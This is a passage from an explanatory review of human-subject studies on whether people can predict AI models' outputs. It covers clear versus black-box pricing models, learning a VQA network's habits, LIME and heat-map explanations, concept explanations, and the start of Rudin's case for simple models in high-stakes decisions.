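The group that was best at predicting the model's output was the worst at catching its mistake. This can happen because the two tasks require different knowledge. A person can predict an output of $1.5 million from the formula alone, but recognizing that it is wrong requires knowing something about apartments and noticing that this one is unusual.

The black-box groups guessed too low when they predicted what the model would output for the unusual apartments, an error that happened to help them. They apparently assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, as a sensible person would. People who expect a model to share their judgment will mispredict it when it makes a mistake they wouldn't make themselves.

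### Tracing the cause

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people with clear models corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment about as much as people with black boxes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, both involving the order of the steps.

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final price while their guess at the model's output was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed that output accurately, so when the model overpriced an apartment, they saw a higher number than the black-box groups did. In the third experiment, everyone instead saw the price they had given before seeing the model.

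The other is information overload, by which the researchers mean that a crowded display draws attention away from the case itself. People looking at weights and products fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The researchers distinguish this from strain on working memory, the limit people usually cite when they argue for simplicity. Participants in the third experiment had already studied each apartment once with no model on the screen, so they had a better chance of spotting the oddity.

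The fourth experiment separated these explanations. The researchers recruited 800 new participants, used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed its output, so nobody could anchor on that guess. Half the participants saw a highlighted message above each unusual apartment pointing out its strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider it. A second invented apartment was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula priced it at $1.14 million. The table gives the average prices.

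| Version of the model | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the price by about $110,000 less than the other group on each apartment. Anchoring on their own guesses cannot explain this, because they hadn't made any. With the message, both groups gave lower prices, and the gap between them disappeared on the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant on the smaller one. This would be expected if the clear model's users had overlooked the layout until the message made them look.

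The result fits information overload but does not establish it. A display with two weights and one subtraction contains little information. Perhaps the visible sum made the price look justified, so that people noticed the three bathrooms but deferred to the arithmetic anyway. A message telling them to take the layout into account would have helped in that case too. Overload also does not fully fit the earlier experiments. If the amount of detail were the whole cause, people with the clear eight-feature model should have been the worst at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment, but in both experiments their average price was lower than that of people with the clear two-feature model. Anchoring explains this better, since people who could not predict the eight-feature model had less accurate guesses to anchor on. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record how participants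 reasoned, for example by interviewing them or having them think aloud, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software presenting a model should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hide the workings until someone asks for them. They tested the warning only on apartments they had picked themselves. A real system would have to detect unusual cases automatically, perhaps with a second model, and users would get no warning about the ones it missed.

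Hiding the workings from everyone would have a drawback too. The researchers could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had seen the $350,000 weight and realised how it would affect the predicted price of a small apartment with too many bathrooms. People looking for faults in a model can use its weights this way, even if people pricing one apartment after another apparently do not.

### What the linear models leave open

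These experiments give mixed support to the case for simple models. When the workings were visible, people predicted a model with two features far better than one with eight, even though that difference is tiny by the standards of modern software. But showing the workings helped people predict the model only when it had very few features, and even then it didn't help them take good advice or reject bad advice. An organisation that publishes a moderately complicated formula cannot assume that its customers will predict the results better than if they had only seen examples.

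All the models were linear regressions, and all the participants were lay users pricing apartments in a single short session. Other kinds of clear model may be easier or harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested one that plots each feature's effect, with the plot's shape able to change depending on the values of other features. Participants answered 83.2 per cent of five warm-up questions correctly. But 13 of the 25 participants rated themselves advanced or expert, and the main comparison was with another clear model, so the result provides little evidence about lay users or the effect of hiding the workings.

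The black-box models in the apartment experiments were also linear. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that participants had no reason to think so, and argue that their reactions should carry over to models with far more complicated internals. That is reasonable for trust, which depends on what people believe about a model, but less convincing for simulation error. A person who studied the ten training examples was learning a pattern in which more space and more bathrooms always meant a higher price, and a neural network's outputs need not be so regular.

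## Learning a neural network's habits from examples

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether people could learn to predict a neural network's behaviour from examples. The network, a 2016 model the researchers nicknamed Vicki, takes a photograph and a typed question and picks one of 1,000 possible answers. According to their 2017 precursor, *It Takes Two to Tango*, it learned from 248,349 pairs of questions and images. It scored 62.2 per cent on a standard test, the best result for any network when its developers published it, while humans scored 83.3 per cent.

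The researchers recruited 280 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?", "What room is this?" or "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 images, one at a time. The first 50 images were for training. Workers in the feedback groups made a prediction for each one and immediately saw what the network had done, along with a running score. The other 50 images were the test, and nobody received feedback on them.

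Some workers did failure prediction. Others did forward simulation, choosing the network's exact answer from a menu of all 1,000.

| Task | Baseline | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the answer be correct? | 58.29% (always guessing "correct") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
| What will the answer be? | 31.43% (each question's commonest answer) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points on the first task and 29.84 on the second. Untrained workers did worse than the baseline on exact answers because they didn't know which of the 1,000 possible answers the network gave most often. Someone who learned only its most common answer to each question, such as "kitchen" for rooms or "black" for umbrellas, would have scored about 31 per cent. Workers with feedback beat that by almost 20 points, so they must also have learned something about how its answers varied between images.

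The workers could not have done this just by answering the questions themselves. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired questions with images at random, and earlier work had found that about 79 per cent of such pairs make no sense. A worker might have to predict what colour the network would give for an umbrella in a photograph without one. The network could not reject the question, so it named a colour even though there was no right answer.

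The result's weakness is its small sample. *It Takes Two to Tango* reports the same scores for the feedback comparison as the later paper, but from only 28 people, spread over both tasks, with and without feedback. The later paper's 280 workers are the total for every version of the experiment. The gain on exact answers is probably too large to be a fluke, but its precise size is uncertain.

### What people picked up

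The network nearly always answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the photograph showed, and workers who noticed this did much better. For "What time is it?", they learned to expect a part of the day, such as "daytime", instead of a clock time, and to connect certain kinds of scene with certain answers. For "How many people are there?", they discovered that the network counted badly and that its answers followed the rough layout of the scene. They also commented that it tended to name the brightest or most widespread colour in the picture. In one set of examples, it answered that the grass was blue for several mostly blue images that contained no grass.

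These habits are short rules that connect something visible in a photograph with a likely output. They don't describe how the network calculates an answer, but they are enough for a mental model in Popowski and colleagues' sense. Popowski and colleagues also expect an AI model to be easier to predict when its concepts match the user's, and here they often didn't. For example, the network's concept of "the colour of the umbrella" was closer to "the main colour in the picture". Workers could apparently learn a mismatch like this from feedback, as long as it was simple.

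Before they have seen any examples, people tend to expect too much. In one part of *It Takes Two to Tango*, 88 people with no training judged whether the network would succeed on a wide variety of questions. They predicted success 75.46 per cent of the time, but it succeeded only 61.52 per cent of the time. Their predictions were right 59.88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. They did better than that only when the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight. They were especially overconfident about counting, which was one of the tasks such networks did worst.

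The format of the examples also made a difference. The researchers trained another 14 people on exact answers using montages, each made up of 4 to 16 images for which the network had given the same answer. The montages made the answers easier to guess during training, when this group scored 68.7 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for people trained on single images. But on the test, which used single images, the montage group scored only 41.6 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the single-image group. The researchers suspect that looking for what the images in a montage had in common distracted people from the details that mattered in each one.

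### Confidence bars and heat maps

Some workers also saw one of three explanations alongside each image:

- Confidence bars showed how much probability the network gave to each of its five likeliest answers, without naming the answers.
- Attention maps highlighted the parts of the image and the words of the question to which the network gave most weight during its calculation.
- Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted the parts of the image that contributed most to the network's top answer.

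None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference on either task, whether the researchers showed them throughout, only during training, or only during the test to people who had received no feedback. One worker commented that the network could focus on the right spot and still get the answer wrong. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

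In the 2017 version of the experiment, only 14 people did each task with each type of explanation, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Later researchers have tested heat maps on other models, but here there is also reason to think that one of the explanations contained little useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built several automatic predictors of the network's failures, which give an idea of how much useful information each source contained.

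| What the automatic predictor used | Failures and successes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the top answer, with a single cut-off | 60% |
| The five highest confidences | 61.43% |
| Features of the question and the image | 65% |
| Features of the question and the Grad-CAM map | 73.14% |
| The confidences for all 1,000 answers | 81% |

A program trained on tens of thousands of examples of the five confidences did barely better than always guessing "correct", which scored 58.29 per cent, so workers who ignored the confidence bars lost very little. The program that used the Grad-CAM maps did better than the one that used ordinary image features, so the maps seem to have contained a signal that people couldn't find in 50 examples.

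The workers' 75.75 per cent falls between the last two rows of the table, but the researchers warn against using these results to compare the abilities of people and machines, because the conditions were too different. The automatic predictors learned from about 81,000 examples of all sorts of questions, while each worker learned from 50 examples of the same question they were tested on.

### When the mistakes have no obvious pattern

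Workers could predict an opaque network's answers in this experiment, but the conditions were favourable. The network was crude, its biases were regular, and each worker dealt with only one question. The experiment did not test whether what workers learned about rain would help them predict an answer about umbrellas. Even so, people had less success with a system that performed a simpler task.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 Mechanical Turk workers to predict how a classifier would sort photographs into baseball and not baseball. Most had no experience with image classifiers. A neural network turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) used those numbers to classify it. The system was more than 90 per cent accurate overall, but the researchers chose harder images for the experiment.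 Workers saw three blocks of 20 images, and the classifier got 14 right in each block. After every prediction, workers learned what the classifier had decided.

One condition of the experiment showed one image at a time, as in ordinary learning from examples. In the other, each image in the second and third blocks came with its four nearest neighbours, the photographs closest to it according to the network's numbers. The table gives the average number of correct predictions out of 20.

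| Condition | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours added from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always assuming the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Feedback alone never brought people up to the baseline. They would have done better to ignore the classifier and give their own label as the prediction every time. Workers in the single-image group labelled about 98 per cent of the photographs correctly, so they would have scored about 13.8 this way. Instead, they tried to work out when the classifier would go wrong and often guessed the wrong cases. One wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." More successful workers changed their theories as they went. One had expected bats and gloves to matter most but came to think the field and the uniforms mattered more.

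The neighbours helped, but by the last block they had raised the average only 0.3 above the baseline. It is also unclear whether people were learning the classifier's habits. They did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class the classifier was going to choose, which would also happen if they were using the neighbours as a hint. The researchers did not later remove the neighbours to see what people had retained. Workers who saw the extra images also became worse at labelling the photographs themselves, going from 98.9 per cent correct to 92.4 and then 93.4 per cent.

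The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the gap. One likely cause is the pattern of mistakes. A person can tell from a few examples that a network always answers "no" about rain, but it is much harder to say what six misclassified sports photographs have in common.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this idea directly by inventing an assistant, Marvin, whose mistakes they could control. Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could not judge the objects on their own, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they rejected Marvin's advice and had the answer computed for them.

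In the easiest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted one description, such as small circles, and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her bad decisions in the first 45 rounds. Workers earned less when the objects Marvin got wrong fitted either of two descriptions ("red and square, or small and circular") instead of just one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more features to consider.

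Workers had more trouble when Marvin's errors were partly random. They still improved with practice when it was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects inside the description and always right about those outside it. When it was also wrong about 15 per cent of the objects outside the description, they barely improved, and only about half made the best choice in a given round. Caution may explain some of this. Accepting advice on an object outside the description now earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who had found the pattern might still have decided that the advice wasn't worth the risk.

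Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the patterns look easier to learn than they are. Their result still helps explain why a large network can be easier to predict than a small one if its outputs follow a simpler pattern.

### Relying on one's own perception

If the mistakes have no obvious pattern, people may rely on what they see themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how well this works, using pictures that other researchers had generated to fool neural networks. The pictures look like abstract patterns to most people, but the networks confidently classify them as familiar objects. Two hundred people with no training saw 48 of these pictures, each with the label chosen by AlexNet, an influential image classifier, and a label taken at random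 from another picture. They picked AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

With all 48 labels to choose from, 88 per cent of participants matched AlexNet more often than chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that only two matches in 48 were enough to count as beating chance. They reanalysed the data and found that people had matched the network on about 10 per cent of images, compared with 2 per cent for guessing, and that nobody had matched it on half of them.

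Another group in Zhou and Firestone's study was asked only what each picture looked like, with no mention of a machine. They matched AlexNet as often as the people who had tried to think like it, so that effort had added nothing to people's own perception.

That perception may not go beyond colour and shape. For one picture of a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Across ten images with similarly close alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time. These participants received no feedback, so the result doesn't show how much they could improve with practice.

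### Newer systems

Later studies have found that practice can help people predict other kinds of system. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), people predicted which words in a paragraph a question-answering system would select as its answer. Practising on fifteen items improved their predictions in some cases and made little difference in others. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), people taught a system by showing it what to do. They got better at predicting its behaviour over the session whether or not they received explanatory feedback. Those who received it predicted more accurately but felt no more certain.

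More accurate systems give people fewer mistakes to learn from. Fifty examples from a network that is right 58 per cent of the time would contain about 21 failures, compared with about one if it were right 98 per cent of the time. A user of the more accurate network would be surprised much less often, but could use it for weeks without learning what its failures had in common.

Some recent models still have habits as simple as answering "no" about rain. *Seeing the Invisible* (2026) used questions about radio signals to test models that take both images and text. It traced a third of the open models' errors to a preference for a particular answer letter. Further training removed this preference from one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, but left it answering "no" every time on one yes-or-no task. People could presumably learn habits like these quickly, although few lay users will ask a model about radio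 signals.

What users learn can also go out of date. *It Takes Two to Tango* mentions informal tests in which people's skill at predicting one network carried over to another. But Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that replacing a system with a more accurate one can make its users perform worse if the new version fails on cases where they had learned to trust the old one. Few other researchers have compared different patterns of mistakes, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), so there is little evidence on how quickly people relearn a system after its habits change.

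## Giving users simple explanations of complex models

Learning to predict a model's behavior takes dozens of examples, and some patterns are hard to spot. A simple post-hoc explanation could save users this work by showing them what most influenced an output. It also offers a compromise in the argument about simplicity, since engineers can keep a complex model and simplify only the explanation.

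People already give one another simple explanations. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) draw on philosophy and social science to argue that an explanation should include only the most relevant facts. A doctor explaining a flu diagnosis, for example, mentions the fever but not every normal test result. The researchers also built an explanation tool and tested it on ten machine-learning practitioners. Most could use it, but some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, which is how likely an outcome is before anyone looks at the evidence. Lay users would probably struggle with it too.

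### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method designed to explain any model without access to its inner workings. "Local" means the explanation only has to match the model on inputs similar to the one being explained. As Rao showed, this can make the explanation much simpler.

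To explain how a model classified a piece of text, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
4. It picks a few words and fits a linear model to the outputs, in which each word adds a fixed amount to the output or subtracts one.

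The user sees only the chosen words and their amounts. With photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

The explanation for an input x is the simple model g that minimises the sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin [L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)]

The first term, L, measures how badly g matches the complex model f on the altered copies:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight, so a mismatch matters less on copies that are further from the original. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. It could be the depth of a decision tree or the number of features used in a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit of K words, so Ω is zero for an explanation within the limit and infinite for a longer one. K represents how much a person can manage, much like the k in Rao's theorem. They used a constant K and left measuring how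 much users can handle to later work.

Suppose a model gives the two-word review "not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive. LIME can make only four versions of this review, and in this example each deleted word halves a version's weight.

| Version | Model's output f | Weight π | Explanation's output g |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
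| (no words) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The best-fitting linear model starts at 0.1 and adds 0.5 if "not" is present and 0.2 if "bad" is present. Its mismatch L is 1 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.4², or 0.09. If the explanation can use only one word, the best choice is "not", and L rises to 0.11.

The model gives its lowest output to the review that consists of "bad" alone, but a user who read the two-word explanation would conclude that "bad" is a mildly positive word. The word raises the output by 0.50 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 when "not" is absent, but a linear explanation has to describe both effects with one number. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. Longer texts have too many possible versions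 to test, so LIME relies on a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a further source of uncertainty.

LIME can also make a model's faults easy to see. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation for one message gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who saw this could predict that the classifier would do badly on text from elsewhere.

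### Predicting before and after an explanation

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict a model's individual outputs, to test whether explanations helped. The researchers required participants to have taken at least one course in computer science or statistics because the explanations used ideas such as conditional probability. The participants therefore had more relevant training than most lay users.

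They predicted the outputs of neural networks that did one of two jobs. One job was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to judge from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or facts with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the output, such as the presence of a particular word.
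- Prototype showed a similar known case and the features that made it similar.
- Decision boundary showed a series of small edits that would change the output.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. Half the edits changed the output.

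The table shows how many percentage points participants gained after seeing explanations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The two left columns group the results by subject, and the two right columns group them by test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
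| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on personal records and Prototype's gain on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons in the table, about one would probably pass the usual threshold by chance even if the explanations did nothing. In most of the other comparisons, the intervals are wide enough to include real gains of several points. The experiment is better evidence that explanations don't reliably produce large gains than that any particular method works or fails.

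If LIME's gain on personal records is real, it may be because the same features recur in every record. Someone who learns that a certain level of education raises the output can apply this to the next person's record. With reviews, learning the weight for "bittersweet" only helps with other reviews that contain the word.

A useful explanation needs to include enough information for a reader to predict how a change to the input will affect the output. For example, a network classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and an edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". The edit kept all the positive words, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Five of the six people given either LIME or Prototype explanations predicted this correctly,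 up from three before they saw the explanations.

The other review described "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edit changed three words, including "human" to "devoid", and the output became negative. LIME had started from a baseline of 0.91 and given each of its five words a weight smaller than 0.04, so a reader would conclude that no single word mattered much. After seeing the various explanations, only 7 of 13 people predicted that the output would flip.

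Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The composite explanation received one of the highest average ratings for both reviews and personal records, but it produced no clear improvement. In the counterfactual test, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for personal records. Hase and Bansal point out that these results don't rule out a link between ratings and accuracy, but the results don't support using ratings instead of testing.

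### Heat maps that show where but not what

Larger experiments have tested explanations of image classifiers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk. They assigned each person to a single condition because everyone in Hase and Bansal's study saw the same items first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have caused some of the improvement.

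Participants went through three rounds. In each, they studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heat maps, but only for the images they studied. One group saw placebo maps, computed from the image without using the network.

There were three tasks, each with about 240 participants after screening:

- Huskies and wolves. The researchers had trained the network on biased photographs, so it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass instead of the animal.
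- Leaves from two plant families that people without training could not easily tell apart by shape.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

On the two animal tasks, the researchers balanced the images between the network's successes and failures, as Hase and Bansal had done. The table gives average scores over the three rounds for the placebo and three of the six types of heat map.

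| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised the score on huskies and wolves by about 21 points, far more than any explanation did in Hase and Bansal's experiment. On leaves, three of the six explanation types produced significant gains of 8 to 10 points. No type helped with the foxes, which is consistent with the null result for heat maps in image question answering. Colin and colleagues take the placebo scores to suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on leaves, people shown placebo maps did slightly better than people shown no map.

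The researchers considered three possible reasons for the difference between tasks. One was faithfulness, which they measured by removing the highlighted pixels and checking how much the network's output changed. But the maps for foxes were no less faithful than the others, and some of the most faithful types of map were among the least useful on the other two tasks. Another was complexity, which they estimated from how far a computer could compress each map. Simpler maps were associated with better predictions on one of the tasks, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes.

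Their preferred explanation is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If the map keeps highlighting snow, a person can name the snow and use it to predict the next output. If it highlights a fox's ears, the person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, width or colour. In support of this, an automated measure of visual similarity showed that the highlighted parts of the two kinds of fox were very alike, and that the highlighted parts differed more on the tasks where maps helped.

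This is plausible, but three tasks are not enough to establish it. The fox images also included both successes and failures from a network with no known shortcut. Perhaps its mistakes followed no rule that anyone could have learned from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

### Picking the more accurate model

Users may want to learn from an explanation whether a model is any good. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether they can, using 796 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers questioned three assumptions: that simpler models are easier to interpret, that a simple explanation makes any complex model interpretable, and that any explanation is better than none.

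Workers saw bar charts of the most important features for two models that priced Airbnb listings, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both in New York. Some models were linear regressions, either ridge or lasso, and their weights served as the explanation. Others were black boxes explained by SHAP, which, like LIME, scores each feature's contribution to an output. A placebo group saw random scores. The table shows how often workers picked the more accurate model.

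| Explanation | 19 features | 8 features added |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 19 features, no group did much better than guessing. With eight more features, the SHAP group did much better than the others and the ridge regression group did worse than the placebo group, so the supposedly simpler model was not consistently easier to judge. The number of features shown in the chart, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were marginally useful and sometimes led to worse decisions.

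The methods were not compared on equal terms. With the larger set of features, the two SHAP models had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, a difference that might show up in almost any explanation. With the smaller set, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, which left little to detect. The placebo group's 60.2 per cent also suggests that some workers ignored the charts and chose the model with the smaller error on the one listing shown. With the larger set, that choice was right six times out of ten.

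This task differs from predicting a model's output, because a user might know exactly what price a model will give and still not know whether another model would be more accurate. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' finding that people are best at predicting the outputs of a clear two-feature model.

### Explaining with concepts

If heat maps fail because they don't show what the model responds to, explanations based on concepts might work better. A network's intermediate calculations produce long lists of numbers. Concept-based methods look for patterns in these numbers that recur across many inputs, label each pattern with a name or typical words, and estimate how much it contributed to the output. For instance, the explanation might be that the model classified a biography as a surgeon's mainly because of a pattern associated with hospitals.

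The weak point is the name given to a pattern, because a pattern that is useful to the network may not match any concept that people have, and a misleading label could be worse than none. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding and labelling concepts in text classifiers, but it used language models in place of human participants. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has proved people would rank the methods in the same order. The explanations clearly helped the language models only when the researchers hid the names of the classes, for example by replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, the models could apparently answer from prior knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also finds that language models in this role can answer without using the explanations.

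There is little evidence from human studies on whether concept-based explanations help people understand models. Colin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with artificial images in which such explanations didn't help people identify the features that biased a model. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants classified beer reviews and news items themselves, then predicted a model's outputs while looking at an explanation. The researchers had picked items on which the models were 80 to 90 per cent accurate, so participants could predict that share of the outputs just by giving the right category each time.

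Other recent human studies have similar limits. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to identify the object in a photograph after an explanation method had masked part of it. They succeeded in 89.7 per cent of trials with the new method and 91.7 per cent with Grad-CAM, but chose the new method as the best explanation in 60.1 per cent of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2 per cent. The identification task tests whether the explanation leaves enough of the object visible, and people could do it without knowing anything about the model.

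Lay participants in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) said they understood SHAP charts better when text accompanied them, but they were rating their own understanding. *CoAX* (2026) reports that contribution scores help more as the number of features grows, but its experiments used simulated users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests people's predictions, but with explanations that language models write about themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviews earlier work and describes the evidence as mixed: some formats improved people's predictions, while others made no difference or were even associated with worse predictions.

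### Reading too much into an explanation

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, showed this with 200 people in Britain, 79 per cent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease, a logistic regression and a decision tree. These models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were accurate, so any misunderstanding came from how people read them.

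For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to tell whether one statement was true, but not the other. For example, a chart of overall feature importance might show that glucose affects the model's predictions most, but not whether raising someone's insulin would raise or lower their predicted risk.

| Explanation | Statement the explanation settled | Statement it did not settle |
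|---|---|---|
| Plot of how two features change the output | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual ("had your glucose been 150...") | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, so on three of the four explanations people were worse than chance at recognising that they lacked the information to draw a conclusion. The two formats they read best were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one.

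Training doesn't necessarily make explanations easy to understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what European data-protection law requires of explanations. Some of its expert participants found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the plots could mislead. One participant nevertheless noted that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". A refused applicant may only need to know which fact to dispute.

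Predicting the next output is harder, because the user has to turn an explanation of past cases into a rule for new ones. Simplifying the explanation is most likely to help when the model relies on a feature that the user can recognise in new cases and that has roughly the same effect each time, such as snow behind a wolf. It tends to mislead when the effect depends on something the explanation leaves out. For example, a user who sees that "bad" counted as positive in a review that said "not bad" will misjudge the next review that contains "bad".

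Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits alongside it, or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. For example, an importance chart could carry a note that it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Xuan and colleagues did not test such notes, and each one gives the user more to read.

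## Simple and black-box models compared on public-policy tasks

Explanations of complex models can mislead, so an organisation might prefer a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use such models whenever a decision could seriously harm someone, as with bail or medical treatment. She says that simple models are usually nearly as accurate as black boxes, or equally accurate, and that explanations of black boxes are unsafe to rely on.

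### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns structured data, such as tables with columns for age or number of past arrests, where each column has an everyday meaning. She writes that on such data, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often perform no significantly better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a list of three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

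- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

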